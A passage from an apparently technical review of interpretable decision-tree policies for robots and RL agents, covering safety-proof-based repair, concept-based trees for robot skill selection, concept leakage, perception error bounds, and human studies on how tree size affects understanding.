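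The tree then trains on the task again. Half of the practice runs start in the regions that led to failures, and half start in the usual states so that the tree still works there. This training can change any threshold, tested feature or action in the tree. The verifier checks the new tree, and for cart-pole, the program keeps it only if it is provably safe for at least as many steps as the old one. For the mountain car, the new tree must provably reach the goal from more of the starting states than the old one.

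König and colleagues compared this with an otherwise identical loop in which every practice run started in the usual states:

| Task | Result | Before | With counterexamples | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Runs ending in a full proof | – | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| | Mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |
| Cart-pole | Mean number of steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
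| | Mean return (maximum 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |

The cart-pole step counts are lower bounds because the verifier often ran out of memory. Most of the improvement on both tasks came from further training and repeated checking, which both loops include. The counterexamples mainly sped up that improvement. On cart-pole, two rounds with counterexamples achieved as much as ten rounds without them. The 60 mountain-car runs all began from the same six policies, so they provide narrower evidence than 60 runs from separate policies would.

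On cart-pole, the repaired trees were provably safe for longer but balanced the pole for less time on average. König and colleagues suspect this happened because practice runs ended after 200 steps, while the return counts up to 500. That can't be the whole explanation, because the loop without counterexamples had the same limit and its return fell much less. Starting half of the practice runs close to a failure may also have made some trees worse at ordinary balancing. The median return was still 492, so a minority of the trees accounted for most of the loss.

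### Does a local edit stay local?

Changing the action at one leaf does not change the actions at the others. But it changes where the robot goes next, so the other leaves may then receive states that rarely reached them before.

The two-test cart-pole tree shows how this can happen. Suppose an engineer decides that leaf B is a mistake, because it pushes left while the pole leans right, and changes its action to a push right. In the earlier example state, the pole leans slightly right (θ = 0.02) and is swinging left (ω = -0.25). The original tree pushes left, which slows the swing. The edited tree pushes right four times in a row, until the angle falls below -0.014 and leaf A takes over:

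| Time (seconds) | θ | ω | Action of the edited tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | -0.25 | right |
| 0.02 | 0.015 | -0.54 | right |
| 0.04 | 0.004 | -0.83 | right |
| 0.06 | -0.012 | -1.12 | right |
| 0.08 | -0.035 | -1.41 | left (leaf A) |
| 0.10 | -0.063 | -1.12 | left (leaf A) |

Leaf A still pushes left, as it should, but the pole is now swinging too fast for one push to stop it. After a tenth of a second, the angle exceeds 0.06 radians, the limit Schilling and colleagues proved for the original tree. Their proof doesn't apply to the edited tree, even though only one word changed.

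Kresse and colleagues designed their repair method, ReachECO, to deal with such effects. It works on controllers that, like trees, choose one action for each box of states. If the verifier finds a box that leads to a violation, the program tries other actions there. If none of them works, it moves back one step and tries again, looking one step further ahead. If a car is already too close to stop, the search moves back to the moment when it should have started braking.

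A repair can also conflict with an earlier one, because two runs may need different actions in the same box. The program therefore looks for a combination of actions that satisfies all the repairs it has found so far. It then restarts the verification from the earliest step the changes could affect. If the program finishes successfully, the repaired controller has a safety proof, but it can stop without finding a repair.

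In one task, a car has to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. ReachECO made all five test controllers provably safe by changing about 13 per cent of their boxes, and the average reward rose. When the researchers also specified the states in which a crash was already unavoidable, ReachECO needed to change only 8 per cent. Retraining the controllers with the same information until they passed verification changed 97 per cent.

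The simulated car that had no failures in 1,000 test runs still failed verification, and ReachECO needed to change only 39 boxes. The tests had almost never visited some of these boxes. If the reported violation was a false alarm, the changes replaced good actions.

Such patches would clutter a tree that people have to read. Separating a small box from the rest of a leaf can take two tests per feature, one for each side. With four features, 39 patches could add as many as 312 tests.

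### How far should a repair spread?

A repair that affects only the exact state where a failure was found is usually too narrow, since the robot will probably fail in similar states too. Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, measured the difference between narrow and broader repairs on policies made of 20 trees.

Here, a fault is a decision that can take the system from a state where it could still stay safe to one where safety is no longer certain. If a car speeds up and later can't stop, speeding up is the fault. A program searches for unsafe runs and finds the faults in them. It then makes the smallest total change to the scores in the tree's leaves that will make the policy choose a different action in each state where a fault occurred.

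Suppose a policy with two trees has to choose between accelerating and braking:

| | Accelerate | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Score from tree 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Score from tree 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The car accelerates, but lowering tree 1's score for accelerating from 0.5 to just under 0.3 makes it brake instead. The lower score also applies to every other state in the same leaf of tree 1, so the car will switch to braking in some of those states too.

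For comparison, the researchers added trees that penalise the bad action only in the exact state where each fault occurred. They tested both repairs mostly on starting states that the program had not used for debugging. In a car-following task, the original policy was unsafe from 22.4 per cent of these states. Changing the leaf scores reduced this to zero and raised the share of runs that reached the goal from 77.6 to 100 per cent. With the exact repairs, the unsafe share stayed at 22.4 per cent, even though the program had corrected 2,224 faults. The verifier ran out of memory on this task, so neither result is a proof.

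Spreading a repair can also make a policy worse. In a block-stacking puzzle, correcting 15 faults through the leaf scores removed all the unsafe starts, which had been 1.3 per cent of the total. But the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 91.8 to 37.3 per cent, because the policy began to cycle through the same moves. In a related puzzle, correcting a single fault this way lowered that share from 92 to 78 per cent, while the exact repair removed the unsafe starts without lowering the share.

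Cascioli and colleagues say that making policies safe reduced their success in reaching the goal only in block-stacking. Their table shows that success also fell in one transport problem, from 17.2 to 13.8 per cent, though by less than in block-stacking. Six of the final policies in their main table have a safety proof.

### Testing a rule by taking it away

A rule can be faulty even if the robot usually succeeds after following it. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026) looks for such rules in a tree that helps a simulated warehouse robot when it gets stuck. A separate controller drives the robot, while the tree decides every two seconds whether the robot should carry on, wait, plan a new route or call a person. When the tree has no suitable rule, a large language model supplies an answer, which can become a new rule.

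After each run, the program replays it with one of these interventions removed. The intervention was needed if the robot now fails or arrives clearly later. It was harmful if the robot now arrives clearly sooner or succeeds where it had failed. The program retires a rule after ten unnecessary or harmful interventions, unless the rule was needed in more than a tenth of the replays.

One rule made the robot wait whenever a pedestrian was in its path. It looked successful because the pedestrian usually walked on and the robot then continued. Replays showed that waiting was often pointless, and in all three repetitions of the experiment the program retired the rule after six runs. With replay, the robot handled an average of 198 of 200 training layouts correctly, compared with 192 for a version that only collected rules. On 100 new layouts, the tree built with replay averaged 94.7, the one built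 without it averaged 92, and a set of handwritten rules scored 95.

A bad rule sometimes came back after it was removed. When the robot drove the same layout repeatedly, the language model taught the removed waiting rule again in two of nine runs. Hand-edited trees could have a similar problem, because retraining from the original expert may bring back an action that an engineer removed.

The method needs a simulator that can repeat a run almost exactly. Ceder and colleagues have not yet tested it on a physical robot, where errors in the simulator could make the labels less reliable.

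### Do trees help engineers debug faster?

Roth and colleagues suggest that a software engineer who knows nothing about reinforcement learning could improve a policy by editing its tree, but they did not test this. Their own edits required programs that define each fault precisely, and writing those takes knowledge of the robot and some programming. In toy Pong, the people who found the repair had also invented the method for training the tree.

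None of these studies timed engineers or compared their work on a tree with their work on a network. A fair comparison would give one group a tree and another a network with the same fault, let each use the usual tools, including retraining for the network, and measure how long they took and how many new faults they introduced. The tree's size would probably affect the result. Bastani and colleagues could examine a 31-node tree by hand, but in the 1,429-node navigation tree, a program chose which nodes to change.

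## What if the robot sees through a camera?

The cart-pole and navigation trees test quantities that are already measured and named. Many current robots act on camera images, and a tree that tests pixels is no easier to understand than a neural network. Researchers have responded by giving a tree the output of a network that labels what is in the image, by letting a tree choose among ready-made skills or settings, and by fitting trees to individual neurons.

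### Why a tree needs named features

A small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. A tree could test any of them, for example whether pixel 4,012 is below 0.3. Anyone can carry out that test, but they would learn nothing about the scene from it, because the same pixel, near the top edge, might show a cupboard in one image and the robot's own arm in the next.

Compressing the image first doesn't solve the problem. In *ReShap*, a neural network reduces the Ms. Pac-Man screen to 16 numbers, and a decision tree tests those numbers. One path checks that feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, then chooses action 7. The path doesn't show whether any of these features relates to a ghost. The trees for Lunar Lander are much more informative because they test velocity, angle and leg contact.

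When a policy's features have names, a reader can also see when it pursues the wrong goal. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes small tree programs that play Atari games using quantities such as the vertical distance between paddle and ball. In Seaquest, the player is supposed to rescue divers, but the divers were not among the policy's most important features, and it was earning its reward by fighting sharks.

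A robot in an ordinary building has no such list of quantities to start from. *X-Nav Technical Report* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that followed a spoken-style instruction to walk about 100 metres from an office lobby to a shop in a neighbouring building. Its navigation model, MELIOR, receives only the instruction and colour images from the robot's head camera, and outputs either movements or a point to walk to. The model represents the route only implicitly, in its weights and recent input, so a tree would have no "distance to the door" variable to test. For the last few metres, the robot uses a separate skill that keeps an explicit record of the target's outline and position. One of the reasons the report gives is that nobody can inspect how an end-to-end model represents the target.

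### ConceptTree: a tree behind a network

*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns each image into a list of named concepts, such as "bread inside microwave". A decision tree uses these concepts to choose a skill, such as "open the microwave" or "move the bread to the plate", and a separately trained controller carries it out. Wen, Liu and colleagues tested the system on a Franka robot arm watched by a fixed side camera.

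The system learns in four steps:

1. A language model, such as GPT-5.4, reads the task description, the available skills and the correct order of steps, and proposes yes-or-no statements about the scene. The researchers remove any that are vague, redundant or impossible to see. Between 11 and 21 remain for each task.
2. GPT-5.1 looks at recorded images and marks every statement true or false. To save queries, it labels only the first of every 50 frames, and the other 49 receive the same labels.
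3. A fixed, general-purpose image network converts each image into 512 numbers. A small trained layer converts these into one value between 0 and 1 for each concept.
4. Standard software fits a tree with axis-aligned splits to the concept values, using the skill from the recorded demonstration as the correct answer.

The small layer learns from two goals at once:

total error = concept error + λ × skill error

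The concept error is low when the values match GPT-5.1's labels. The skill error is low when a simple linear model can predict the correct skill from the values, and λ sets the weight of this error. Training takes less than two minutes per task and uses only five demonstrations. The robot doesn't need either language model after training.

A single image is sometimes not enough to choose the next skill. When the robot heats bread, the closed microwave looks much the same before and after the robot sets the switch, but the robot needs a different next skill in each case. The tree can also test the concept values from the previous decision, which raised its score on the bread task from 36 to 85 per cent.

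That score is the completion rate, the share of a task's decisions that the system gets right before its first mistake. If the fifth of seven decisions is wrong, the rate is 4/7, or 57 per cent. The average results, all with access to the previous step, were:

| Task | Decisions | Vision-language model alone | Linear model on the concepts | ConceptTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 9 | 43% | 100% | 95% |
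| Heating bread | 7 | 68% | 80% | 85% |
| Preparing iced cola | 9 | 20% | 87% | 95% |
| Brewing coffee | 11 | 5% | 18% | 37% |

The linear model used the same concept values as the tree, so the difference between the last two columns comes from how each one makes decisions. The tree was better on three of the four tasks. On the coffee task, where the robot has to notice details such as whether a cup contains dark liquid, even the tree usually went wrong before the halfway point.

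These figures measure individual skill choices, not completed meals. Whenever the system chose a wrong skill, the researchers recorded the error and then made the robot execute the correct one. The tree was therefore never tested in the situations its own mistakes would have caused, and its demonstrations, unlike data gathered with DAGGER, contain no examples of them.

### Correcting a concept by hand

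In one bread-heating run, the bread was already in the microwave and the robot should have closed the door, but the system chose "open the microwave". The decision path showed that the value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, below the tree's threshold of 0.578. When the researchers changed only this value, to 1.0, the tree chose "close the microwave".

To find the concept value to change, Wen and colleagues compare the wrong path with every path that ends in the correct skill. They pick the one that shares the most tests with the wrong path before splitting from it, and look at the test where the two split. If the image contradicts the concept value at that test, the fault lies in perception. If the value is right, the fault is more likely in the tree itself. This search requires someone to know the correct skill beforehand.

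The correction fixes only one decision. It does not change the image network, so a similar picture may produce 0.555 again. A lasting repair requires editing the tree or retraining. The researchers show one such correction for each task but do not report how often the method works.

ConceptTree lets a person read how a scene description leads to a skill. They can see that the robot acted as if the bread were outside the microwave, but not why the network gave that image a value of 0.555. The arm's movements are also opaque, because the controllers behind the skills are learned from images too.

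### Can a concept carry hidden information?

A value labelled "bread inside microwave" may contain information about something else. Researchers call this concept leakage, and trees offer a good way to see it. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the correct answer, c is the list of true yes-or-no labels, ĉ is the list of graded values from the network, and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. The leakage is zero if the labels already contain all the information about y that is in the graded values.

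The method first fits a tree to the yes-or-no labels. It then lets each leaf split further on the graded values of concepts already tested on the path to that leaf. Any improvement must therefore come from information that the labels lack. For example, two species of woodpecker had identical labels for the available concepts, so the first tree couldn't separate them. The extended tree separated them by testing whether the network was at least 70 per cent sure of a "solid breast pattern". This split tests the network's confidence, though a reader would take it as a test of the bird's breast.

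The effect can be large. When the task was to recognise handwritten digits from concepts such as length and thickness, a tree restricted to yes-or-no values was right 47 per cent of the time. With graded values from a network trained on concepts and digits together, accuracy rose to 83 per cent. But the network's accuracy on the concepts themselves fell from 90 to 83 per cent, so the values described the digit's shape less well even though they helped the tree identify it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that even accurate concepts can leak.

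Leakage could occur in ConceptTree because its tree tests graded values, and the skill error rewards the network for putting clues about the next skill into them. On the coffee task, raising λ from 0 to 1 increased the completion rate from 44 to 80 per cent, with the best tree depth chosen for each setting. On the cola task, raising it from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the rate from 95 to 74 per cent, and Wen and colleagues suggest that a strong skill signal can distort the concepts. The thresholds are also odd for yes-or-no statements. The tree treats 0.555 as "no" for the bread, but in another task it treats a cabinet door as open at only 0.29. These results don't prove leakage, because the skill signal might just make the concepts easier to tell apart, and the researchers report no direct test.

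*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one such test. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carry no information about the images, and retrains the model. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10 per cent with ten equally common answers. An earlier type of model that gets its concepts without human labels failed this test badly, because it predicted the answer from the graded values.

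According to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), correcting a concept by hand in a leaky model can make its answers worse, because the person's value replaces the hidden information that the model was using. Rounding every value to yes or no leaves much less room for such information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses this approach.

But rounding can greatly reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is then useful. On a bird-recognition task with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage was right 48 per cent of the time, and one with 500 extra unnamed values was right 73 per cent of the time. Some leaky models stopped responding to corrections, but extra training with all the concepts set to their true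 values largely fixed this. Leakage also makes a robot harder to inspect, because the named concepts then explain only part of each decision.

### Trees that choose settings

A tree can also control how a robot behaves around a person while conventional software handles its movements. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) used a language model to write such trees for people with paralysis. The trees are based on what people say after watching the robot work, since there is no expert network to imitate.

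The system writes one tree for each of three settings: the robot's speed, how often it announces what it is doing, and how far it stays from the user. Suppose a user dislikes the robot coming close on one side. Gemini 2.5 Flash first relates the comment to the person's medical background and needs, using a standard framework from occupational therapy. It then writes down a default, any exceptions and the reason for each, and converts them into yes-or-no questions. A tree for distance might look like this:

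```
Is the robot approaching the user's side?
├── yes: keep a large distance
└── no:  keep a medium distance
```

Because language models can give different answers to the same request, the system repeats the process ten times. A second model, GPT-5.1, checks that every question tests one observable condition, that its two branches are distinct, and that every path ends in a permitted setting. The system keeps the highest-scoring set of trees, or sends it to a person for review if no set gets a perfect score. This check covers only the trees' form, so a tree with the large and medium distances swapped could still pass.

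Ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a mobile robot preparing a meal and gave feedback in three ways. Speaking or typing freely took about six minutes on average, and a questionnaire took about four. Comparing pairs of settings was exhausting, and people completed about 41 of 153 comparisons before the 30-minute limit. Two experts then checked the finished decision trees and found all 42 preferences that the language model had inferred. Occupational therapists mostly judged the trees safe and faithful to the users' wishes.

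No robot ran these trees in the study. The videos showed default settings, and a person remotely controlled the robot's arm. Shankar and colleagues say that a standard task planner could read the trees, but they leave tests on a physical robot to future work. The user can read the choice of settings and check it against what they asked for. The language model's interpretation of the comment is harder to check, although the model writes down its reasons. The robot also needs some way to test the tree's conditions. If it has to judge from camera images whether it is approaching the user's side, that judgement is as opaque as ConceptTree's 0.555.

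### Trees that describe single neurons

The neural network can also stay in control, while decision trees describe what its neurons respond to. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) ran trained policies and recorded the output of individual neurons along with the true state of the world. For each neuron, they fitted a tree that predicts its output from the state. Each path through the tree describes a situation in which the neuron gives a particular response.

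In half-cheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, one neuron followed the rhythm of the gait. Its tree used the position of the back thigh and the speed of the front shin to determine roughly whether the foot was on the ground or in the air. Another neuron was most active when the runner was about to trip or flip forward, so monitoring it might give early warning of a fall.

The method also works for policies that take only images as input. In one simulation, a network learned to keep a car in its lane using the front camera. The trees described the network's neurons in terms of the car's heading and its distance from the lane centre, neither of which the network received as input. One neuron responded in finer detail when the car was to the right of the centre. Since the true state may be unavailable on a real road, a trained classifier infers the most likely decision path from a neuron's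 output.

Such descriptions are clearest when each neuron deals with one kind of situation, a property called disentanglement. Wang and colleagues measured how much more closely each decision path was linked to its best-matching neuron than to the next best. In the driving task, one compact type of network scored 0.39, and the five others scored between 0.14 and 0.20. The compact network also had comparatively few and short decision paths. The researchers used path length as a stand-in for human understanding and did not test the trees on people.

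The trees show when a neuron is active, but not how the neurons jointly produce a steering command, and they are only surrogates. People also choose the quantities that the trees may test. If a neuron responds to shadows on the road and nobody has recorded shadows, its tree will describe it using recorded quantities that correlate with them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen quantities may not capture what the policy has learned.

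### Why a proof about the tree is not enough

A proof about a tree covers what the tree does with the values it receives, not whether those values are accurate. In the bread example, one could prove by following the path that the tree correctly closes the microwave when "bread inside microwave" is 1.0. That proof would still be valid even though the robot made the wrong choice with the bread inside, because the value the tree received was 0.555.

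The same applies to the cart-pole if a camera estimates the pole's angle with an error of up to 0.01 radians. If the true angle is -0.02, the tree should push left, but an estimate of -0.012 falls on the other side of the -0.014 threshold, where the tree may push right. For every true angle between -0.024 and -0.004, a verifier would have to consider both branches of the test.

Finding the 0.01 is harder, because no equation gives the largest error a network can make on a real image. A common approach is conformal prediction, which measures the errors on a sample of images and chooses a bound that new errors will exceed only with a small, known probability. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) point out in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* that such bounds can make the final safety guarantee far too cautious. They let the bound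 vary with the robot's state, so that a large error in one place doesn't widen the bound everywhere. This gave tighter guarantees for a mountain car. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to a small racing car with a laser scanner and merges overlapping reachable sets to keep their number down.

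Error bounds help less with concepts, where a mistake can turn "yes" into "no". In the bread example, the error was 0.445. A verifier that has to allow errors that large must follow both branches of the test whenever the bread is inside, including the branch that leads to the wrong skill.

Other researchers model the images themselves. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, note that the usual check, which changes each pixel by a small amount, misses many real effects. A slight turn of the camera, for instance, changes thousands of pixels in a coordinated way. Their method bounds the images that a given state can produce, then applies the usual tools for states. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a learned surrogate and tracks all the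 observations the surrogate can generate. Such a proof covers only the surrogate's images, which may not include glare or a dirty lens.

Similarly, a statistical guarantee holds only for conditions like those in the sample. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore adds a separate step that checks the guarantee against data from the place where the robot will work.

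## At what size can a person no longer follow the tree?

Named features make each test readable, but a tree with hundreds of tests can still be too big to take in. A person can trace a single decision even in a tree with thousands of nodes, because it uses only one path. To know the whole policy, they have to read every path, which becomes impractical in much smaller trees. Studies that varied the size of trees or rule sets found that people had more trouble with longer rule sets and with questions that took them deeper into a tree, but the largest examples had about ten rules, while trees that control robots often have hundreds.

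### Counting the rules and the tests

When every test has two branches, the number of leaves follows from the number of nodes, N:

leaves = (N + 1) / 2

Each leaf is one if-then rule, and its conditions are the tests on the path from the root to that leaf. VIPER's 769-node Pong tree therefore has 385 rules, and its 9,757-node half-cheetah tree has 4,879.

A tree of depth d has at most 2ᵈ leaves, so a depth of 9 allows up to 512 leaves and a depth of 13 allows up to 8,192. The Pong tree therefore needs a depth of at least 9, and the half-cheetah tree at least 13. The half-cheetah tree has almost 13 times as many rules, but if both trees were perfectly balanced, it would need only four more comparisons per decision.

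Real trees are less balanced, because CART chooses the splits that best separate the actions and doesn't try to keep the paths short. The navigation trees of Roth and colleagues and the quadrotor tree of Schilling and colleagues show the difference:

| Tree | Nodes | Leaves | Shortest possible depth | Actual depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 177 | 89 | 7 | 10 |
| Obstacle avoidance, MSVIPER | 411 | 206 | 8 | 16 |
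| Following a person, MSVIPER | 1,681 | 841 | 10 | 20 |
| Obstacle avoidance, VIPER | 2,651 | 1,326 | 11 | 25 |

In the most lopsided case, every test splits off a single leaf. A tree with K leaves can then have a depth of K − 1, which would be 384 for Pong (*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*).

A long path doesn't always make a long rule. If a path tests whether θ is at most 0.2, then at most 0.1, then at most 0.05, only the last condition matters. An axis-aligned leaf region has at most one lower and one upper limit per feature, so a rule for the four-feature cart-pole never needs more than eight conditions, however deep the tree is. Rules from the navigation trees shorten less, because most of the features are yes-or-no values for different cells around the robot. Testing the same cell twice is pointless, so a path of 16 tests can still give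 a rule with close to 16 conditions.

Lipton's simulatability therefore depends mainly on depth when a person works out one action by hand (local simulatability), and on the number of rules when they hold the whole policy in mind (global simulatability). A reader who gets 99 out of 100 tests right would follow a nine-test path without a mistake 91 per cent of the time, but would get through all 384 tests in the Pong tree without a mistake only 2 per cent of the time.

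*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies* describes deep VIPER trees as not simulatable because people can't do the computations themselves. This is a fair description of the policy as a whole, but it goes too far for a single decision, since a person can work through sixteen comparisons, though it is tedious.

### Studies that varied the size

The most direct evidence on trees comes from *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016). Its trees classified examples and did not control anything, but people read classification trees and control trees the same way. In an online survey, 69 people answered 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. For some questions, they classified an example with the tree on the screen. For others, they had to explain, validate or discover something, or rate and compare whole trees. The researchers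 recorded how long people took on each question, whether they answered correctly and how difficult they found it.

The difficulty of a question about a tree depended most on what Piltaver and colleagues call question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer it. The number of leaves, the depth of the entire tree and the number of branches at each test mattered less. A question about a leaf just below the root can be easy even if the rest of the tree is large.

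They also propose measuring a tree by the weighted sum of its leaf depths. For a robot, a natural weight would be the share of decisions that end in each leaf, which makes the sum the average number of tests per decision. If the cart-pole in the running example made half its decisions in leaf A, at depth one, and half in leaves B and C, at depth two, the average would be 1.5. A navigation tree of depth 16 could have a much lower average if the robot spends most of its time on open floor and those states have short paths. An inspector might still care most about the long paths, because they could handle rare and dangerous situations.

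*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier experiment that compared these three formats, using business students who had no experience with any of them. The students had to classify an example, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent. The last task is a global question, because two models can agree on many examples and still differ on one. Decision tables, which list the combinations of conditions in a grid, did better than trees. A tree may therefore not be the easiest format even when it is small, at least for beginners.

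Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the length of rule sets (lists of if-then rules). They recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analysed between 52 and 70 in each. The rules described which foods imaginary aliens preferred or which medicines suited them, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. In the experiments on length, the sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Participants worked out what the rules recommended, checked a suggested answer, or decided whether changing one input would make a right recommendation wrong or a wrong one right.

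Each additional line added about one second to the response time, so a ten-line set took eight or nine seconds longer than a two-line set. Length had no clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues suggest this is because they told people to put accuracy before speed. They also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, more than half of those recruited. Less capable or less patient readers might have made more mistakes with the longer sets.

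The statistics for length are also confusing. According to the text, length had a significant effect on response time only for the food rules. But the table lists p-values of 0.00001 for the medicine rules and 0.003 for the food rules, and only the medicine result is significant after correction for the large number of tests. The estimated effect was similar in both cases, so the conclusion hardly changes.

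The kind of question mattered more than length. In the same experiments, questions about a changed input took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer than questions that only asked for the output, and the odds of a correct answer were more than three quarters lower. Engineers often need to answer such questions, for instance whether the robot would still have stopped if the obstacle had been further away. People who can work out a tree's output correctly may therefore still find it hard to reason about the tree.

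### Is there a threshold?

These studies do not establish a size at which people can no longer follow a tree. Lage and colleagues tested only three lengths and fitted a straight line, which could not have revealed a sudden failure. Ten lines of a rule set are also not equivalent to ten leaves, because a reader may have to scan every line to find the rule that applies, whereas a tree leads the reader to it. The largest tree in the survey by Piltaver and colleagues had 11 leaves, and the Pong tree has 35 times as many, so extending either result to it would be guesswork.

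Other studies conflict on whether larger models are harder to understand. According to Lage and colleagues, a house-price experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others found that people simulated longer models less accurately, unlike the participants who read about aliens. In an older study by Allahyari and Lavesson, 50 students compared pairs of trees and rule sets. Piltaver and colleagues cite it as evidence that more complex models are harder to understand, while Lage and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models are sometimes easier. Both could be right if larger models are usually harder to understand but sometimes agree better with what the reader already knows.

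### Where the limit of five to nine conditions comes from

Some researchers justify shallow trees by saying that people can understand rules with at most five to nine conditions. In *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024) attribute this limit to Feldman (2000) and say that it varies with a person's ability. The limit applies to Boolean complexity, the length of the shortest logical formula equivalent to a concept, usually counted in conditions.

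In the running example, the tree pushes right when θ > -0.014 and ω > -0.201, and pushes left when θ ≤ -0.014 or ω ≤ -0.201. Each formula has two conditions, so its Boolean complexity is two. Written out separately, the tree's three rules contain five conditions. Boolean complexity can therefore be much lower than the number of conditions on the page, but this helps only a reader who finds the shorter formula.

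The range of five to nine also matches the "seven plus or minus two" that the psychologist George Miller made famous in 1956. Lage and colleagues summarise his argument as saying that people can hold about seven items in working memory. It is unclear whether the range comes from Miller's figure. Neither Feldman nor Miller presented it as a limit on the size of a tree. Feldman studied how people learn concepts and Miller wrote about memory, whereas someone checking a printed tree can look back at it as often as they like.

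Miller's items can also be groups. The letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. An engineer might treat "leaning left and swinging left" as one idea, "falling left", and so cope with more tests than a beginner. Grouping works best when the reader already knows the concept. When Lage and colleagues introduced new concepts in their rule sets, each one added about six seconds to the response time. Readers took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept was defined separately and then named than when its conditions were written out wherever they were needed.

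Even if the limit were right, it would apply only to the conditions in a single rule. Nemecek and colleagues restricted their trees to a depth of four, partly because such a tree fits on a sheet of A4. Each rule has at most four conditions, which is within the limit, but the tree can have 16 rules. A perfectly balanced Pong tree with 385 rules would also stay within the limit, because each rule would have nine conditions.

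### Are tree policies called interpretable without evidence?

Conservative Q-Improvement grows a tree during reinforcement learning, and this tree is supposed to be easier for people to understand than a neural network. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects that the original work included no human experiments, so it is unclear to what extent this is true.

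The objection is fair and applies to many of the papers that report only node counts. The cart-pole experiment by Silva and colleagues partly answers it for small trees. But that experiment and the study in *ReShap* tested only individual decisions, and neither shows how quickly understanding declines as a policy grows.

In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies*, nineteen machine-learning practitioners rated Pong policies from four methods on how well they could see which features mattered, how the policy used those features and whether it acted for the right reasons. The tree programs received the highest ratings on all three. The ratings are specialists' opinions and don't measure how well they understood the policies, since people can be confident about a policy they have misread.

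*Distal Explanations* uses a surrogate tree with no more leaves than the agent has actions, because a larger tree could overwhelm people. The paper argues that the small tree predicts the agent's actions with little loss of accuracy, but that doesn't show that this is the size people need. In cart-pole, which has two actions, the tree would have a single test and could not represent the two-test policy.

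The same paper suggests that size is only part of the problem. Thirty people watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations of the agents' behaviour. They referred most often to actions and features, followed by time, usually something the agent would do later. One participant wrote that an agent would train soldiers early so that it could attack soon. A decision path contains the present conditions and the present action, so even the smallest tree doesn't directly explain an action by what the agent will do later.

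### Measuring size without asking people

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers usually report a number they hope is related to understanding, most often the number of nodes or leaves. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, use leaves, but acknowledge that they have not tested this measure on people and that a larger tree with clear features might be easier to read than a smaller one. Leaf count can also depend more on a software setting than on the task. Ringer and Tokic allowed up to 1,024 leaves, and their cart-pole tree grew far larger than the task required.

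Run time is another possible measure of how hard a policy is to follow, because more calculations should take both a computer and a person longer, but it also depends on the software. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies*, trees with 64 tests took 79 microseconds per decision as plain Python programs and 236 microseconds in a standard machine-learning library. The decisions were no easier for a person to work through in Python.

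Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, tried to remove this problem. They rewrote every policy as a plain Python program that carries out one operation at a time, a step they call unfolding. They then measured two things:

- the time needed to choose one action, as a stand-in for the effort of working out a decision
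- the size of the program in bytes, as a stand-in for the effort of reading the whole policy

Unfolding was essential. Without it, policies of the same type scored almost the same even when their sizes were very different.

The two measures can rank policies in opposite orders. A balanced cart-pole tree with 128 leaves has 127 tests but uses only seven of them per decision. A network for the same task with two layers of two neurons each has just 22 weights and biases, but it uses all of them for every decision, which takes 16 multiplications and some additions. The tree therefore needs less work for one decision, while the network is much shorter to read in full.

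Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 policies for 16 simulated tasks. Trees looked more interpretable than networks when judged by running time, but networks sometimes looked more interpretable when judged by program size. No type of policy offered the best balance of reward and simplicity on every task. A network did best on Lunar Lander, and a tree did best on Pong.

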